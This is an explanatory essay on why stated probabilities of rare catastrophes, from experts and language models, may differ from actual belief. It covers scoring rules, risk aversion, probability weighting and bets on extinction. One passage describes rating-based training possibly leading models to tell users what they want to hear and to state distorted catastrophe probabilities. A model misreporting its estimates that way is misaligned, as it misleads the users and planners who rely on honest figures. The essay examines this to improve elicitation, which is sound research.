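# Separating belief from incentive in probabilities stated by AI models and experts for rare catastrophes

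## What a stated probability of catastrophe can mean

Experts, forecasters and AI language models state probabilities for catastrophes such as a nuclear war, an engineered epidemic or the loss of human control over AI. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median probability 41 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) gave for nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people before 2045 was 1%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading language models gave a median probability of 1.1% for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030.

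A stated probability of catastrophe may not match what the forecaster believes. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe strikes about once in 1,000 years, and a forecaster states a probability of 1% for the coming year. That answer is ten times too high, and the error could have at least three different causes.

A forecaster who states a 1% probability of a catastrophe when the correct figure is 1 in 1,000 may really believe 1%. This is misperception, a belief that differs systematically from how often such events happen. Or the forecaster may correctly believe 1 in 1,000, but the 1% was inferred from a bet, an insurance premium or a payment for accuracy, and so also reflects the forecaster's attitude to risk. Someone who dreads a large loss pays more for insurance than the odds alone justify, so a probability calculated from the premium is too high. Or the forecaster may hold the correct belief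 but gain by stating a different number, perhaps because a frightening number attracts funding, or because 1% sounds more responsible than 0.1%. This is a reporting incentive. For a language model, the gain is whatever its developer's training process rewarded.

Each of these causes needs a different correction. If the forecaster misperceives the risk, one can show them how often such events happen, or scale their reports down by a factor estimated from past forecasts. One should also distrust the forecaster's own decisions, which rest on the same wrong belief. If the cause is risk attitude, the method of eliciting the belief needs correcting, but the belief itself does not. For a disaster that would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $10 million at 1 in 1,000 and $100 million at 1%. If the extra $90 million already reflects someone's dislike of risk, a planner who adds a safety margin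 on top of it counts the same caution twice. If the cause is a reporting incentive, the reward has to change. Teaching the forecaster statistics won't help, because they already have the right answer. A fixed correction, such as dividing every 1% by ten, will also fail when the audience changes, because the exaggeration depended on who was listening.

### Belief, report and attitude to risk

A report is the probability that a person or model states, and a belief is the probability that guides their choices, whether or not they state it. Suppose an engineer tells a journalist that the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, but turns down a safeguard that would be worth its cost if the chance were above 1 in 500. Her report is 1%, but her choice suggests that her belief is below 1 in 500. A forecaster's reports are calibrated if they match how often the events happen, so events given a 1% probability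 happen about 1 time in 100.

Expected utility is the standard account of how beliefs lead to choices. For each option, a person multiplies the value she puts on each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the option with the largest total. Suppose she values money by its square root, so $100 is worth 10 units to her and $25 is worth 5. A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing is then worth 5 units, the same as $25 in hand, although it pays $50 on average. Giving up average payout to avoid a gamble is called risk aversion. In this example she has the coin's odds right, and her risk aversion comes entirely from how she values money.

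Probability weighting instead changes how much weight a person gives the chances. A lottery player who knows the odds but pays as though they were better gives a small chance too much weight. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted a curve to people's choices among gambles with stated odds. On their curve for gains, a 1% chance carries about 5.5% of the weight of a certainty, a 50% chance 42%, and a 99% chance 91%. The curve is steep near zero and near certainty, and flatter in between. Extended to 1 in 1,000, which is rarer than any gamble they used, it gives a weight of 1.4% for gains, and the companion curve for losses gives 0.8%. So a person who accurately believes a chance is 1 in 1,000 can behave much like someone who believes it is 1% and takes that number at face value.

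Weighting probabilities and misperceiving them look the same to an observer. One way to tell them apart is to give the person the true odds. This gives them a reason to change their decision if they had misperceived the odds, but not if they already knew the odds and were weighting them.

### Whether a language model has beliefs

Nobody can observe a person's belief directly. Researchers who elicit beliefs often judge a method by how well its numbers predict what people do, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). With a language model, it is unclear whether there is even a belief to elicit. The model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then train further on answers rated by people or other models.

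*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes two things a model's "confidence" might mean. For a mentalist, a degree of belief is a real state inside the system that, together with what the system values, causes its behaviour. For a behaviourist, it is a summary of choices. If someone chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would who gave an event a 1 in 1,000 chance, then 1 in 1,000 is her degree of belief, and there is no further fact about what she believes. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it in the mentalist sense. They think it is plausible that models have such states, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

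In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four requirements for a model's internal representation of truth: it must be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. The "use" criterion requires the representation to play the role of a belief in determining what the model writes. In their example, a model recommends an umbrella to someone about to go out in the rain. A researcher then shifts the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that the representation was guiding the advice.

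Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs, partly because the usual tools for eliciting people's beliefs do not transfer to models. A researcher can offer a model a bet or promise to pay it for accuracy, but the model cannot collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Yamin and colleagues nevertheless apply the idea of use to behaviour. They count a stated probability as a candidate belief if the model's choices change with it and contain no further information about the outcome. If a model repeatedly states 10% for each of two patients but treats only the one who turns out to be ill, its choices contain information that the stated number leaves out. This behavioural reading takes belief to be the probability that guides choices. Its advantage is that researchers can apply it to both experts and models without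 settling what goes on inside either.

The opposing doubt is that a model's stated probability is only text and expresses no belief. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, a question taken from a well-known survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and the question and its published answers may well have been in the training data. Kauk concludes that the 10% is unlikely to be an independent judgement, and remarks that "model outputs are not beliefs". A good forecasting record would not remove the doubt either.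 Keeling and Street quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

The general claim that stated probabilities are "only text" now looks too strong. Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities imperfectly summarized what models' choices revealed in medical diagnosis, but the gaps were small for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that for the best models a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the model's other answers about the same case. However, the lowest probability at which their instructions told a model to act was 5%, so much of the doubt remains about whether a stated 1 in 1,000 affects what a model does.

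A belief in this sense belongs partly to the trained network and partly to the particular run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each passage of reasoning. Differences between the passages accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case.

### Next word, written number, implied probability

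A researcher can get at least three probabilities from one model, and they may differ. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain why using a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Before writing each word, a model computes a probability for every word it might write next, so a researcher can read off the probability of "heads". That probability partly reflects habits of language, since models lean towards writing "heads" even when the prompt describes a fair coin. Training for correct answers moves it further from 60%, because the best single guess is always heads, and a model that guesses perfectly would give "heads" a probability of 100%. Habits of language could matter a good deal for catastrophes, because people write about nuclear war far more often than it happens.

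The written number is what the model produces when a user asks for a probability outright. Wagner and Abend argue that this is the sound way to get the probability of an event from a language model, short of training a separate estimator. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) likewise treats a printed probability as separate from the probabilities of the words. However, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, who found that the confidence models express in words is less reliable, and more prone to overconfidence, than the confidence recovered from word probabilities. This finding conflicts with Wagner and Abend's argument less than it seems to, because it concerns whether a model's own answer is correct rather than whether an event such as a catastrophe will happen.

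Written numbers are also noisy. When Kauk repeated the same query, differences between models and their settings accounted for only 54% of the variance in single answers, compared with 85% when five runs were averaged. Asking a yes-or-no question a hundred times and counting the answers is not a reliable alternative because, as Keeling and Street point out, the count depends on the temperature, a setting the user chooses that sharpens or flattens the next-word probabilities. At a temperature of 0.1, a 60–40 split between two words becomes 98–2.

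The implied probability comes from the model's choices. Suppose a model must recommend for or against a precaution. A needless precaution means a loss of 1 unit, and a catastrophe without the precaution means a loss of *r* units. If the model accepts those losses as stated, it should recommend the precaution once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in *r* + 1. A model that acts on a belief of 1% should therefore switch to recommending it at *r* = 99. If it writes 1% but doesn't switch until *r* = 999, its choices imply a probability of 1 in 1,000.

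*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) gives an example of this kind of mismatch. A model's stated probabilities of making a choice produced a markedly different demand curve from the one its actual choices implied. The parallel with catastrophes is loose, because the model was describing its own choices and not an outside event. Implied probabilities can also mislead, since a model that is not risk-neutral would switch at a different *r* from a risk-neutral model with the same belief.

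### Rare events and high stakes

All of this would matter less if outcomes could show whether a stated probability was accurate. For everyday events they can, because a forecaster who gives a 1% chance to events that happen once in 1,000 times soon has a record that shows the error. For catastrophes the record is thin or missing. Williams and colleagues note the lack of precedents for nuclear use since 1945, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes estimates of existential risk from AI as based on theory and judgement about things that have never occurred, with no standard method for producing them. Even a hundred separate risks would not help much. The chance that none of them occurs is 37% if each has a 1% chance and 90% if each has a chance of 1 in 1,000, so a record with no catastrophes is weak evidence for deciding between the two. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion has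 the same limitation, since researchers can apply it only to claims whose truth they already know.

Errors at this end of the scale are also easy to overlook. The gap between 0.1% and 1% is less than one percentage point, and anyone who answers in whole percentages cannot report 1 in 1,000. (Kauk's prompt invited models to use as many decimal places as they needed.) In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median of 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. That rise is only 1.2 percentage points, but it increases expected deaths fivefold, from 300 a year to 1,500. Payments for accuracy tend to fall only slightly for errors of this size, even under a proper scoring rule, which makes honest reporting the best choice for anyone maximising their expected score.

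The pressure to state a probability that differs from one's belief grows with the stakes. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported one such high-stakes estimate from inside an AI company, after a colleague of the researcher had resigned over similar concerns. Nothing in the story suggests that the researcher misstated their belief, but a public number like that can move opinion and policy, and everyone who states one knows this. Experts have a reason to overstate the risk, because they lose little if they say 1% and nothing happens, but look reckless if they say 0.1% before a disaster. Other pressures, such as loyalty to an employer or the fear of seeming alarmist, push estimates down, so the direction of the distortion is not obvious in advance.

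Models have no reputation to protect in this sense, but their training may affect the probabilities they state. Herrmann and Levinstein describe training on human ratings as making models better at telling users what they want to hear, and Yamin and colleagues suggest that such tuning may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. If raters prefer an answer that treats extinction as a serious possibility, training can favor 1% over 0.1%, whatever probability the model's choices would imply. The event is too rare for outcomes to correct the number.

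## Theory: how risk attitudes change a scored report

A proper scoring rule ties a forecaster's payment to the outcome, to give her a reason to report what she believes even though outcomes may be too rare to expose her errors. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009) notes that such rules, in their usual form, are valid only for people who maximise expected value. A forecaster who dislikes risk, or who gives small chances too much weight, does better by reporting a different probability from the one she believes, and for rare events the reported probability can be ten times her belief.

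### The quadratic and logarithmic scores

A forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r*. *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011) uses a version of the quadratic score that pays her 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. These amounts are fractions of the maximum payment, which the researcher chooses. A report of 1% earns 0.0199 if the event happens and 0.9999 if it doesn't, while a report of 50% earns 0.75 either way.

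Her expected payment is *p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²), which simplifies to

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *r* = *p*. So reporting her true belief maximises her expected payment, and any other report lowers it by the square of the difference between the report and her belief.

The logarithmic score is ln *r* if the event happens and ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't. Both are negative, so a researcher who pays people by this score adds a fixed sum. The expected score is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). Per unit of increase, raising *r* slightly adds *p*/*r* to the expected score and subtracts (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*). The gain is larger when *r* is below *p* and the loss is larger when *r* is above it, so the best report is again *p*.

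### What risk aversion does

Now let the forecaster value money by a utility function *u*, and write *u*′ for the value to her of a little more money. Let *S*₁ be her payment if the event happens and *S*₀ her payment if it doesn't. Raising the report increases *S*₁ and reduces *S*₀. Because the score is proper, a risk-neutral person who believed exactly *r* would gain nothing by moving away from *r*, which means that the increase in *S*₁ must stand to the reduction in *S*₀ as 1 − *r* stands to *r*. Our forecaster multiplies the increase by *p* × *u*′(*S*₁) and the reduction by (1 − *p*) × *u*′(*S*₀). At her best report the two balance, which gives

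*r*/(1 − *r*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *u*′(*S*₁)/*u*′(*S*₀).

The odds she reports are the odds she believes, multiplied by the ratio of what an extra dollar is worth to her if the event happens to what it is worth if it doesn't. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, derives the same condition for any number of outcomes.

For an unlikely event, an honest report leaves her with less money if the event happens. A risk-averse person values extra money more when she has less of it, so the multiplier is above 1 and she reports a higher probability than she believes. She accepts a slightly lower payment if the event doesn't happen in exchange for a higher one if it does. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that with two outcomes, risk aversion pulls the report towards 50% but never past it,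 and that greater risk aversion pulls it further. Someone who enjoys risk reports a probability too close to zero.

Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who believes an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance will report 0.79% if she values money by its square root and considers the payment separately from her other money. If she reported her actual belief, 0.1%, she would get almost the whole top payment if nothing happened and 0.002 of it if the event occurred. A little more money would be worth 22 times as much to her in the second case, so she raises her report. At 0.79%, she gives up only 0.00006 of the top payment if nothing happens, and her payment if the event occurs is nearly eight times as large, at 0.016. Extra money is then worth about 8 times as much to her if the event occurs. Her reported odds are also about 8 times her believed odds, so she stops there. By the same calculation, a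 belief of 1% leads to a report of 3.6%.

For small probabilities, her report rises roughly with the two-thirds power of her belief. If her belief is ten times smaller, her report is only 4.6 times smaller, so she exaggerates more for rarer events. Her report is 3.6 times her belief when that belief is 1%, about 8 times at 1 in 1,000 and 17 times at 1 in 10,000.

### How much depends on the payment

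These results depend heavily on the assumption that the forecaster ignores her other money. Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences* that existing wealth has the same effect as a fixed fee paid on top of the score. If the forecaster with square-root utility counts savings equal to the top payment, her report drops from 0.79% to 0.14%. With savings of ten times the top payment, it drops to 0.105%. If experts count their savings this way, a financially comfortable expert competing for a modest prize should report close to her true belief. However, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which people were clearly risk-averse over small gambles, which is hard to explain if they were counting everything they owned.

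Economists also often use constant absolute risk aversion, in which utility is *u*(*x*) = −e^(−*ax*) and a larger *a* means more aversion to risk. Under this form, the size of the stakes affects the report but a fixed fee does not. (With square-root utility applied to the payment alone, a fixed fee reduces the distortion and halving the stakes has no effect.) Chambers and colleagues calculate that if *a* is 0.01 per dollar, which they consider high, a quadratic score paying between $0 and $10 can distort a report by only about 10% of the belief. A belief of 0.1% would then be reported as at most 0.11%. For it to be reported as 1%, *a* times the top payment would have to be about 2.4, which means a prize of roughly $240 at their high value of *a*, or $2,400 at 0.001, which they treat as more typical. Risk aversion of this kind is therefore a poor explanation for a tenfold exaggeration when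 the prize is small, and it cannot explain one when there is no prize.

With the log score, constant absolute risk aversion gives an exact formula. The multiplier *u*′(*S*₁)/*u*′(*S*₀) becomes ((1 − *r*)/*r*)^*a*, where *a* is now measured per unit of score, and the condition reduces to

ln[*r*/(1 − *r*)] = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] / (1 + *a*).

The log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, shrink towards zero by the factor 1/(1 + *a*). With *a* = 0.5, a belief of 0.1% is reported as 0.99%, because its log-odds go from −6.9 to −4.6.

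Bickel found that under constant absolute risk aversion the log score usually distorts reports least, but that the quadratic score does better for probabilities near 0 and 1, which include those of rare catastrophes. Suppose both scores pay the same for a correct report of certainty and the same for a report of 50%, and that *a* is 0.1 when the gap between those two payments is one unit. Someone whose belief is 0.1% then reports 0.15% under the quadratic score and 0.24% under the log score. Bickel finds it reassuring that the deviations tend to be small, and these are tiny in percentage points, but 0.24% is more than twice the belief.

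Splitting a catastrophe into several types widens the gap between what a forecaster reports and what she believes. Suppose the forecaster with *a* = 0.5 considers ten mutually exclusive kinds of catastrophe, believes each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and is scored with a log score that covers all ten plus "none of these". She believes the total chance is 0.1%, but her reports for the ten add up to 2.1%. If she were asked about the same catastrophes as a single event, she would have the same belief and report 0.99%.

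### Probability weighting without risk aversion

Suppose instead that the forecaster values every dollar equally but weights probabilities. In rank-dependent utility, the standard model of this, she ranks the outcomes by how good they are for her. The better of two outcomes gets the weight *w*(its probability), where *w* is her weighting curve, and the worse one gets the rest. When she reports a small probability, she is paid more if the event doesn't happen, so that outcome gets the weight *w*(1 − *p*) and the event gets 1 − *w*(1 − *p*).

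She therefore chooses just as a risk-neutral person would who believed the event had probability 1 − *w*(1 − *p*). Since the score is proper, that is the number she reports. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, gives axioms for the curve

*w*(*q*) = exp(−(−ln *q*)^α), with α between 0 and 1,

which raises chances below about 37% and lowers chances above it. With α = 0.65, a 99.9% chance of safety gets a weight of 98.9%, and the remaining 1.1% is her report for an event she believes has a 0.1% chance. A belief of 1% becomes 4.9%.

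Applying the curve directly to the 0.1% would be a mistake, because the result, 3.0%, is the weight the event would have if it were the better-paid outcome. A different curve, the one Tversky and Kahneman fitted for gains, produces a report of 2.3% from the same belief, about double the Prelec figure. Both figures are extrapolations from gambles with less extreme probabilities.

Under probability weighting, different beliefs near zero still produce different reports. A researcher who knew the weighting curve could therefore recover the belief from the report, but the curve is usually unknown. By contrast, Kothiyal and colleagues show that near the middle of the scale a range of beliefs can all lead to a report of exactly 50%, because either outcome looks unattractive to bet on. With α = 0.65, that range runs from about 43% to 57%.

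### One report, several explanations

The reports below all come from forecasters whose beliefs are correct.

| Belief | Square-root utility, quadratic score | Constant absolute risk aversion (*a* = 0.5), log score | Prelec weighting (α = 0.65), quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 0.21% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.79% | 0.99% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 16.6% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

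A report of 1% under the quadratic score could come from a belief of 0.14% with square-root utility, a belief of 0.08% with Prelec weighting, or a risk-neutral person's belief of 1%. Collecting more reports of the same kind would not solve this identification problem, because the columns rise at nearly the same rate and a modest change in the risk-aversion or weighting parameter would remove most of the remaining difference.

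Changing the payment could help distinguish these forecasters. Suppose the researcher adds a bonus, equal to the top payment, which the forecaster receives if the event happens. Kothiyal and colleagues propose payments along these lines, so that the same outcome always pays more. A risk-neutral forecaster who believes 1% still reports 1%. The forecaster with square-root utility no longer needs insurance against the event, so her report falls to almost exactly 0.1%. For the forecaster who weights probabilities, the event is now the better outcome, so it gets the weight *w*(0.1%) and her report rises to 3.0%. All three had reported about 1% before the bonus, but their reports now differ by a factor of up to thirty. The test assumes that each forecaster has only one of these traits and that the bonus would be worth as much after the event as before it.

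A researcher who only wants to recover the belief may not need to separate risk aversion from probability weighting. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, propose a correction that removes both together, based on each person's choices at known odds. It correctly leaves misperception in place, since misperception is part of the belief.

To correct for risk attitudes, a researcher can also set payments by applying the inverse of the forecaster's utility function to the score. For example, someone with square-root utility will report honestly if her payment is the square of the quadratic score, because her utility then equals the quadratic score. But the researcher must know each forecaster's utility function, since a rule that fits one forecaster will be wrong for another whose function differs.

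Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, identify the payment rules that keep honest reporting optimal at every degree of constant absolute risk aversion, so that the researcher doesn't need to know the forecaster's. Leaving aside reports of complete certainty, there are only two kinds. Either the payment doesn't depend on the report, or it is a fixed higher amount when the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount otherwise. Under both kinds, a forecaster earns the same for saying 0.1%, 1% or 40%. The researcher learns at most that she thinks the catastrophe is less likely than not, which the researcher would already have expected. The result covers only payments fixed by the report and the outcome. Rules that add chance to the payment, such as by paying in lottery tickets, can in theory do better.

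### How little accuracy pays near zero

The quadratic score gives even a risk-neutral forecaster very little reason to get a small probability right. Someone who believes 0.1% but says 1% loses, on average, (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 of the top payment, which is less than one cent if the top payment is $100. Someone who believes 50% but says 50.9% loses the same amount, although the first error multiplies the stated risk by ten and the second raises it by less than 2%.

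Sonnemans and Offerman gave their subjects a payment table in which a report of 0% earned 10,000 points if the event did not happen, and a report of 1% earned 9,999. Subjects could answer only in whole percentages, so anyone who believed the probability was 0.1% would have had to choose between 0% and 1%. Reporting 0% would have earned them 0.8 points more on average, which was worth less than a hundredth of a US cent at the experiment's exchange rate of 8,000 points to the guilder.

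With so little at stake, almost any other motive can determine what a forecaster reports. Suppose the top payment is $100 and a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1% also gains 1.8 cents, in attention or approval, for every percentage point she adds to her report. She would report 1%, because below that level exaggerating further reduces her expected payment by less than 1.8 cents per percentage point. The same arithmetic applies when a developer uses the quadratic score as a reward in training a model. It also weakens the bonus test, since forecasters would have to respond to differences in expected payment that most people would not notice.

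The log score gives a stronger incentive to report one's true belief than the quadratic score does. With the two scores again scaled to agree on certainty and on 50%, a forecaster who believes 0.1% but says 1% loses about thirty times as much, on average, under the log score. A forecaster who makes the opposite error, believing 1% but saying 0.1%, loses about twice as much as the first under the log score and the same amount under the quadratic score.

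This sensitivity comes with an unlimited possible loss. Each time the forecaster divides her report by ten, she adds 2.3 units to her loss if the event happens, and if she reports zero, that loss is infinite. No researcher can collect an infinite loss, and the obvious fixes remove the sensitivity. If the researcher caps the loss at what a 1% report would incur, someone who believes 0.1% does best by reporting zero, since going below 1% no longer increases her loss if the event happens. If the researcher instead forbids reports below 1%, the same person reports 1%.

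## Theory: why bets on a catastrophe do not reveal its probability

The calculations so far assume that the event affects the forecaster only through her payment. A catastrophe would also change how much money is worth to her. It might leave her so poor that an extra dollar matters far more than it does now, or leave her with nothing worth buying. This is called state-dependent utility, and it distorts the probability inferred from even a bet of a few cents.

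Consider a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens. A person believes the probability is *p*. An extra dollar is worth *m*₁ to her if the catastrophe happens and *m*₀ if it doesn't. If she buys the ticket at price *q*, she gains 1 − *q* in the first case and loses *q* in the second, so she breaks even when *p* × *m*₁ × (1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) × *m*₀ × *q*. The most she will pay is therefore

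price = *p·m*₁ / (*p·m*₁ + (1 − *p*)·*m*₀).

The price equals her belief only if *m*₁ and *m*₀ are equal. Suppose she believes the probability is 0.1%. If money is worth ten times as much to her in the disaster, she will pay 0.99 cents, as though she believed the probability was about 1%. If it is worth a tenth as much, she will pay 0.01 cents. A ratio of ten is plausible. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of a person's wealth, in which case a disaster that destroys 68% of her wealth would make an extra dollar worth about ten times as much to her.

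Insurance and scored forecasts have the same problem. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she believes he has a 10% chance of staying paralysed. If money is worth twice as much to her when he is well, the same maximum price implies a belief of 18%. Tsakas shows that she would also misreport her belief under a quadratic score, even though she is risk-neutral.

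### Why more bets do not help

Suppose a researcher could watch someone choose among every possible bet on a catastrophe. The bettor values each bet by multiplying the probability they assign to the catastrophe by what the payoff would be worth to them if it happened, then adding the corresponding product for the case where it doesn't. A second bettor thinks the catastrophe is ten times as likely but would get a tenth as much value from money if it happened, so the first product is the same. If the second bettor also values money slightly more when no catastrophe happens, the second product is the same too, and the two make identical choices. The researcher therefore can't tell a belief of 0.1% from a belief of 1%, however many choices she observes.

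Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, explains why scoring rules have the same problem. Each possible report gives the forecaster a particular bet, so choosing a report means choosing among bets. Karni and Safra (1995) state the conclusion in their title, *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities*. The argument assumes that the researcher sees only choices among bets on the event, and that the value of money may depend in any way on whether the event happens. Researchers usually avoid the conclusion by rejecting the second assumption. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this a tacit convention, which the axioms behind the standard definition of subjective probability do not imply.

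*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) had reached a more limited result. In its analysis, the event affects how much an expert values money through her other stakes in the event. If she has no such stakes, a method based on lotteries recovers her belief whatever her attitude to risk. Scoring rules and tickets like the one above also require that the payments be very small or that she value every dollar equally. If she has other stakes and does not value every dollar equally, all three methods can fail. Paying in lottery tickets removes the effect of risk aversion, but the prize itself may still be worth more to her after a disaster. It is hard to see how any expert on a global catastrophe could have no other stakes in it.

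Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that a risk-averse forecaster who will receive a bonus if an event happens states a lower probability for it. Their subjects, who were predicting dice rolls, did the same. Someone who would lose money in a catastrophe has the opposite stake, which raises the probability she states. Armantier and Treich also show that if a forecaster can bet on the event separately, her report stays the same across a range of beliefs.

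### Ways round the problem

Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, propose two procedures for eliciting probabilities from a person whose other wealth depends on the event in ways the researcher can't see. The first assumes that utility is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad any sum of money can be. If the stakes run from a ruinous loss to an enormous gain, winning rather than losing moves the person from near the bottom of the range of utility to near the top, and their hidden wealth hardly matters. In the second, the researcher first infers the hidden wealth from the person's choices and then adjusts for it.

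Tsakas objects that the first procedure needs either enormous payments or hypothetical ones. The second procedure needs a lot of data and does not cover people who care about the event itself. That is a serious limitation for catastrophes, in which people can lose much more than money.

The method in *Belief identification by proxy* infers a person's belief about an event from their answers to questions about something else. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the paralysed man gets an experimental drug or a placebo. A researcher asks his wife how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Once she knows his health, she doesn't care which he got, so she has no reason to distort either answer. If she says 80% and 40%, she must put his overall chance of recovery at 25%, because only that weighting averages the two answers to the 50% set by the coin. She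 therefore gives him a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo, which is the belief the researcher wanted.

The method would be hard to use for rare catastrophes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to adopt a safeguard that halves the risk. The researcher asks how likely it is that the safeguard was adopted, given that no catastrophe happens. Someone who believes the unprotected risk is 0.1% should answer 50.01%, and someone who believes it is 1% should answer 50.13%. Few people could give an answer that precise. The researcher also has to ask the same question given that the catastrophe does happen, and pay for accuracy in that case.

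*Identification of misreported beliefs* offers a test that finds only the direction of the error in a reported probability. Adapted to a catastrophe, the test first asks a forecaster for the probability of the disaster and rewards her report with chances of winning a cash prize. She then chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, heads wins her the prize and funds a safeguard against the disaster, and tails does neither. In the second, heads wins her the prize and tails funds the safeguard. If she prefers the second, she wants the prize when the disaster is more likely. Money must then be worth more to her in the disaster, so her report was too high. But if she thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard can lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points, so almost any other consideration could decide her choice.

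### Bets on extinction

If everyone dies, nobody can collect a winning bet, so *m*₁ in the formula is zero, and so is the price. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes a husband who would be so devastated by his wife's death that no sum of money would matter to him afterwards. He thinks her operation is as likely to fail as to succeed, but he bets as though failure were impossible. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely would pay nothing for a ticket, just like someone who thinks it can't happen.

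The usual solution is for the doubter to pay first. Caplan (2017), an economist who doubts that AI will end the world, paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who fears it will. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. He can spend the money in the meantime and never repays it if he is right.

This bet is also a loan for about thirteen years, and repaying double is equivalent to paying 5.5% interest a year after inflation. Inferring the borrower's belief from the bet therefore requires knowing what interest rate he would pay on an ordinary loan. If he could borrow at zero interest, the bet benefits him on average only if he thinks the chance of doom is above 50%. At 2% a year after inflation, the threshold is 35%, and at 5% it is 6%. If ordinary loans cost him more than 5.5%, he should accept the bet even if he thinks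 there is no risk. Impatience has the same effect as a high interest rate, because someone eager to spend now will accept worse terms.

Default risk also lowers the lender's expected return. A lender who is certain the world will survive, but sees a 10% chance that the borrower won't pay, expects $180, a return of 4.6% a year. He could ask the borrower to set the money aside, but then the borrower would lose most of the benefit of having it before the catastrophe.

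For small risks, these complications outweigh the effect of the belief. If the ordinary interest rate is 2%, a borrower who sees a 0.1% chance of extinction should be willing to repay up to $102.10 on a one-year loan of $100, and one who sees a 1% chance should be willing to repay up to $103.03. A slightly worse credit rating could account for the 93-cent difference.

Even without these problems, a single bet shows only an upper or lower limit on each side's probability. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports a later bet between Caplan and Greg Colbourn on the same terms, $250 now against $500 by 2030. Doubling the money over fewer years implies a higher interest rate, so the terms were less favorable to the pessimist. Colbourn also made a €10,000 bet covering the period to the end of 2027. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the other party puts the risk of extinction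 at about 1 in 10 million a year. Colbourn had said that human-level AI was zero to five years away and would bring doom with a probability of about 90%. Each side of that bet would be acceptable to people with a very wide range of beliefs.

### Reading the risk from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them later. If they expect AI to kill them, they also have less reason to save. Either way, lenders demand more interest. In the simplest textbook version,

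real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction,

where the real rate is the rate after inflation and θ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

In their original January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

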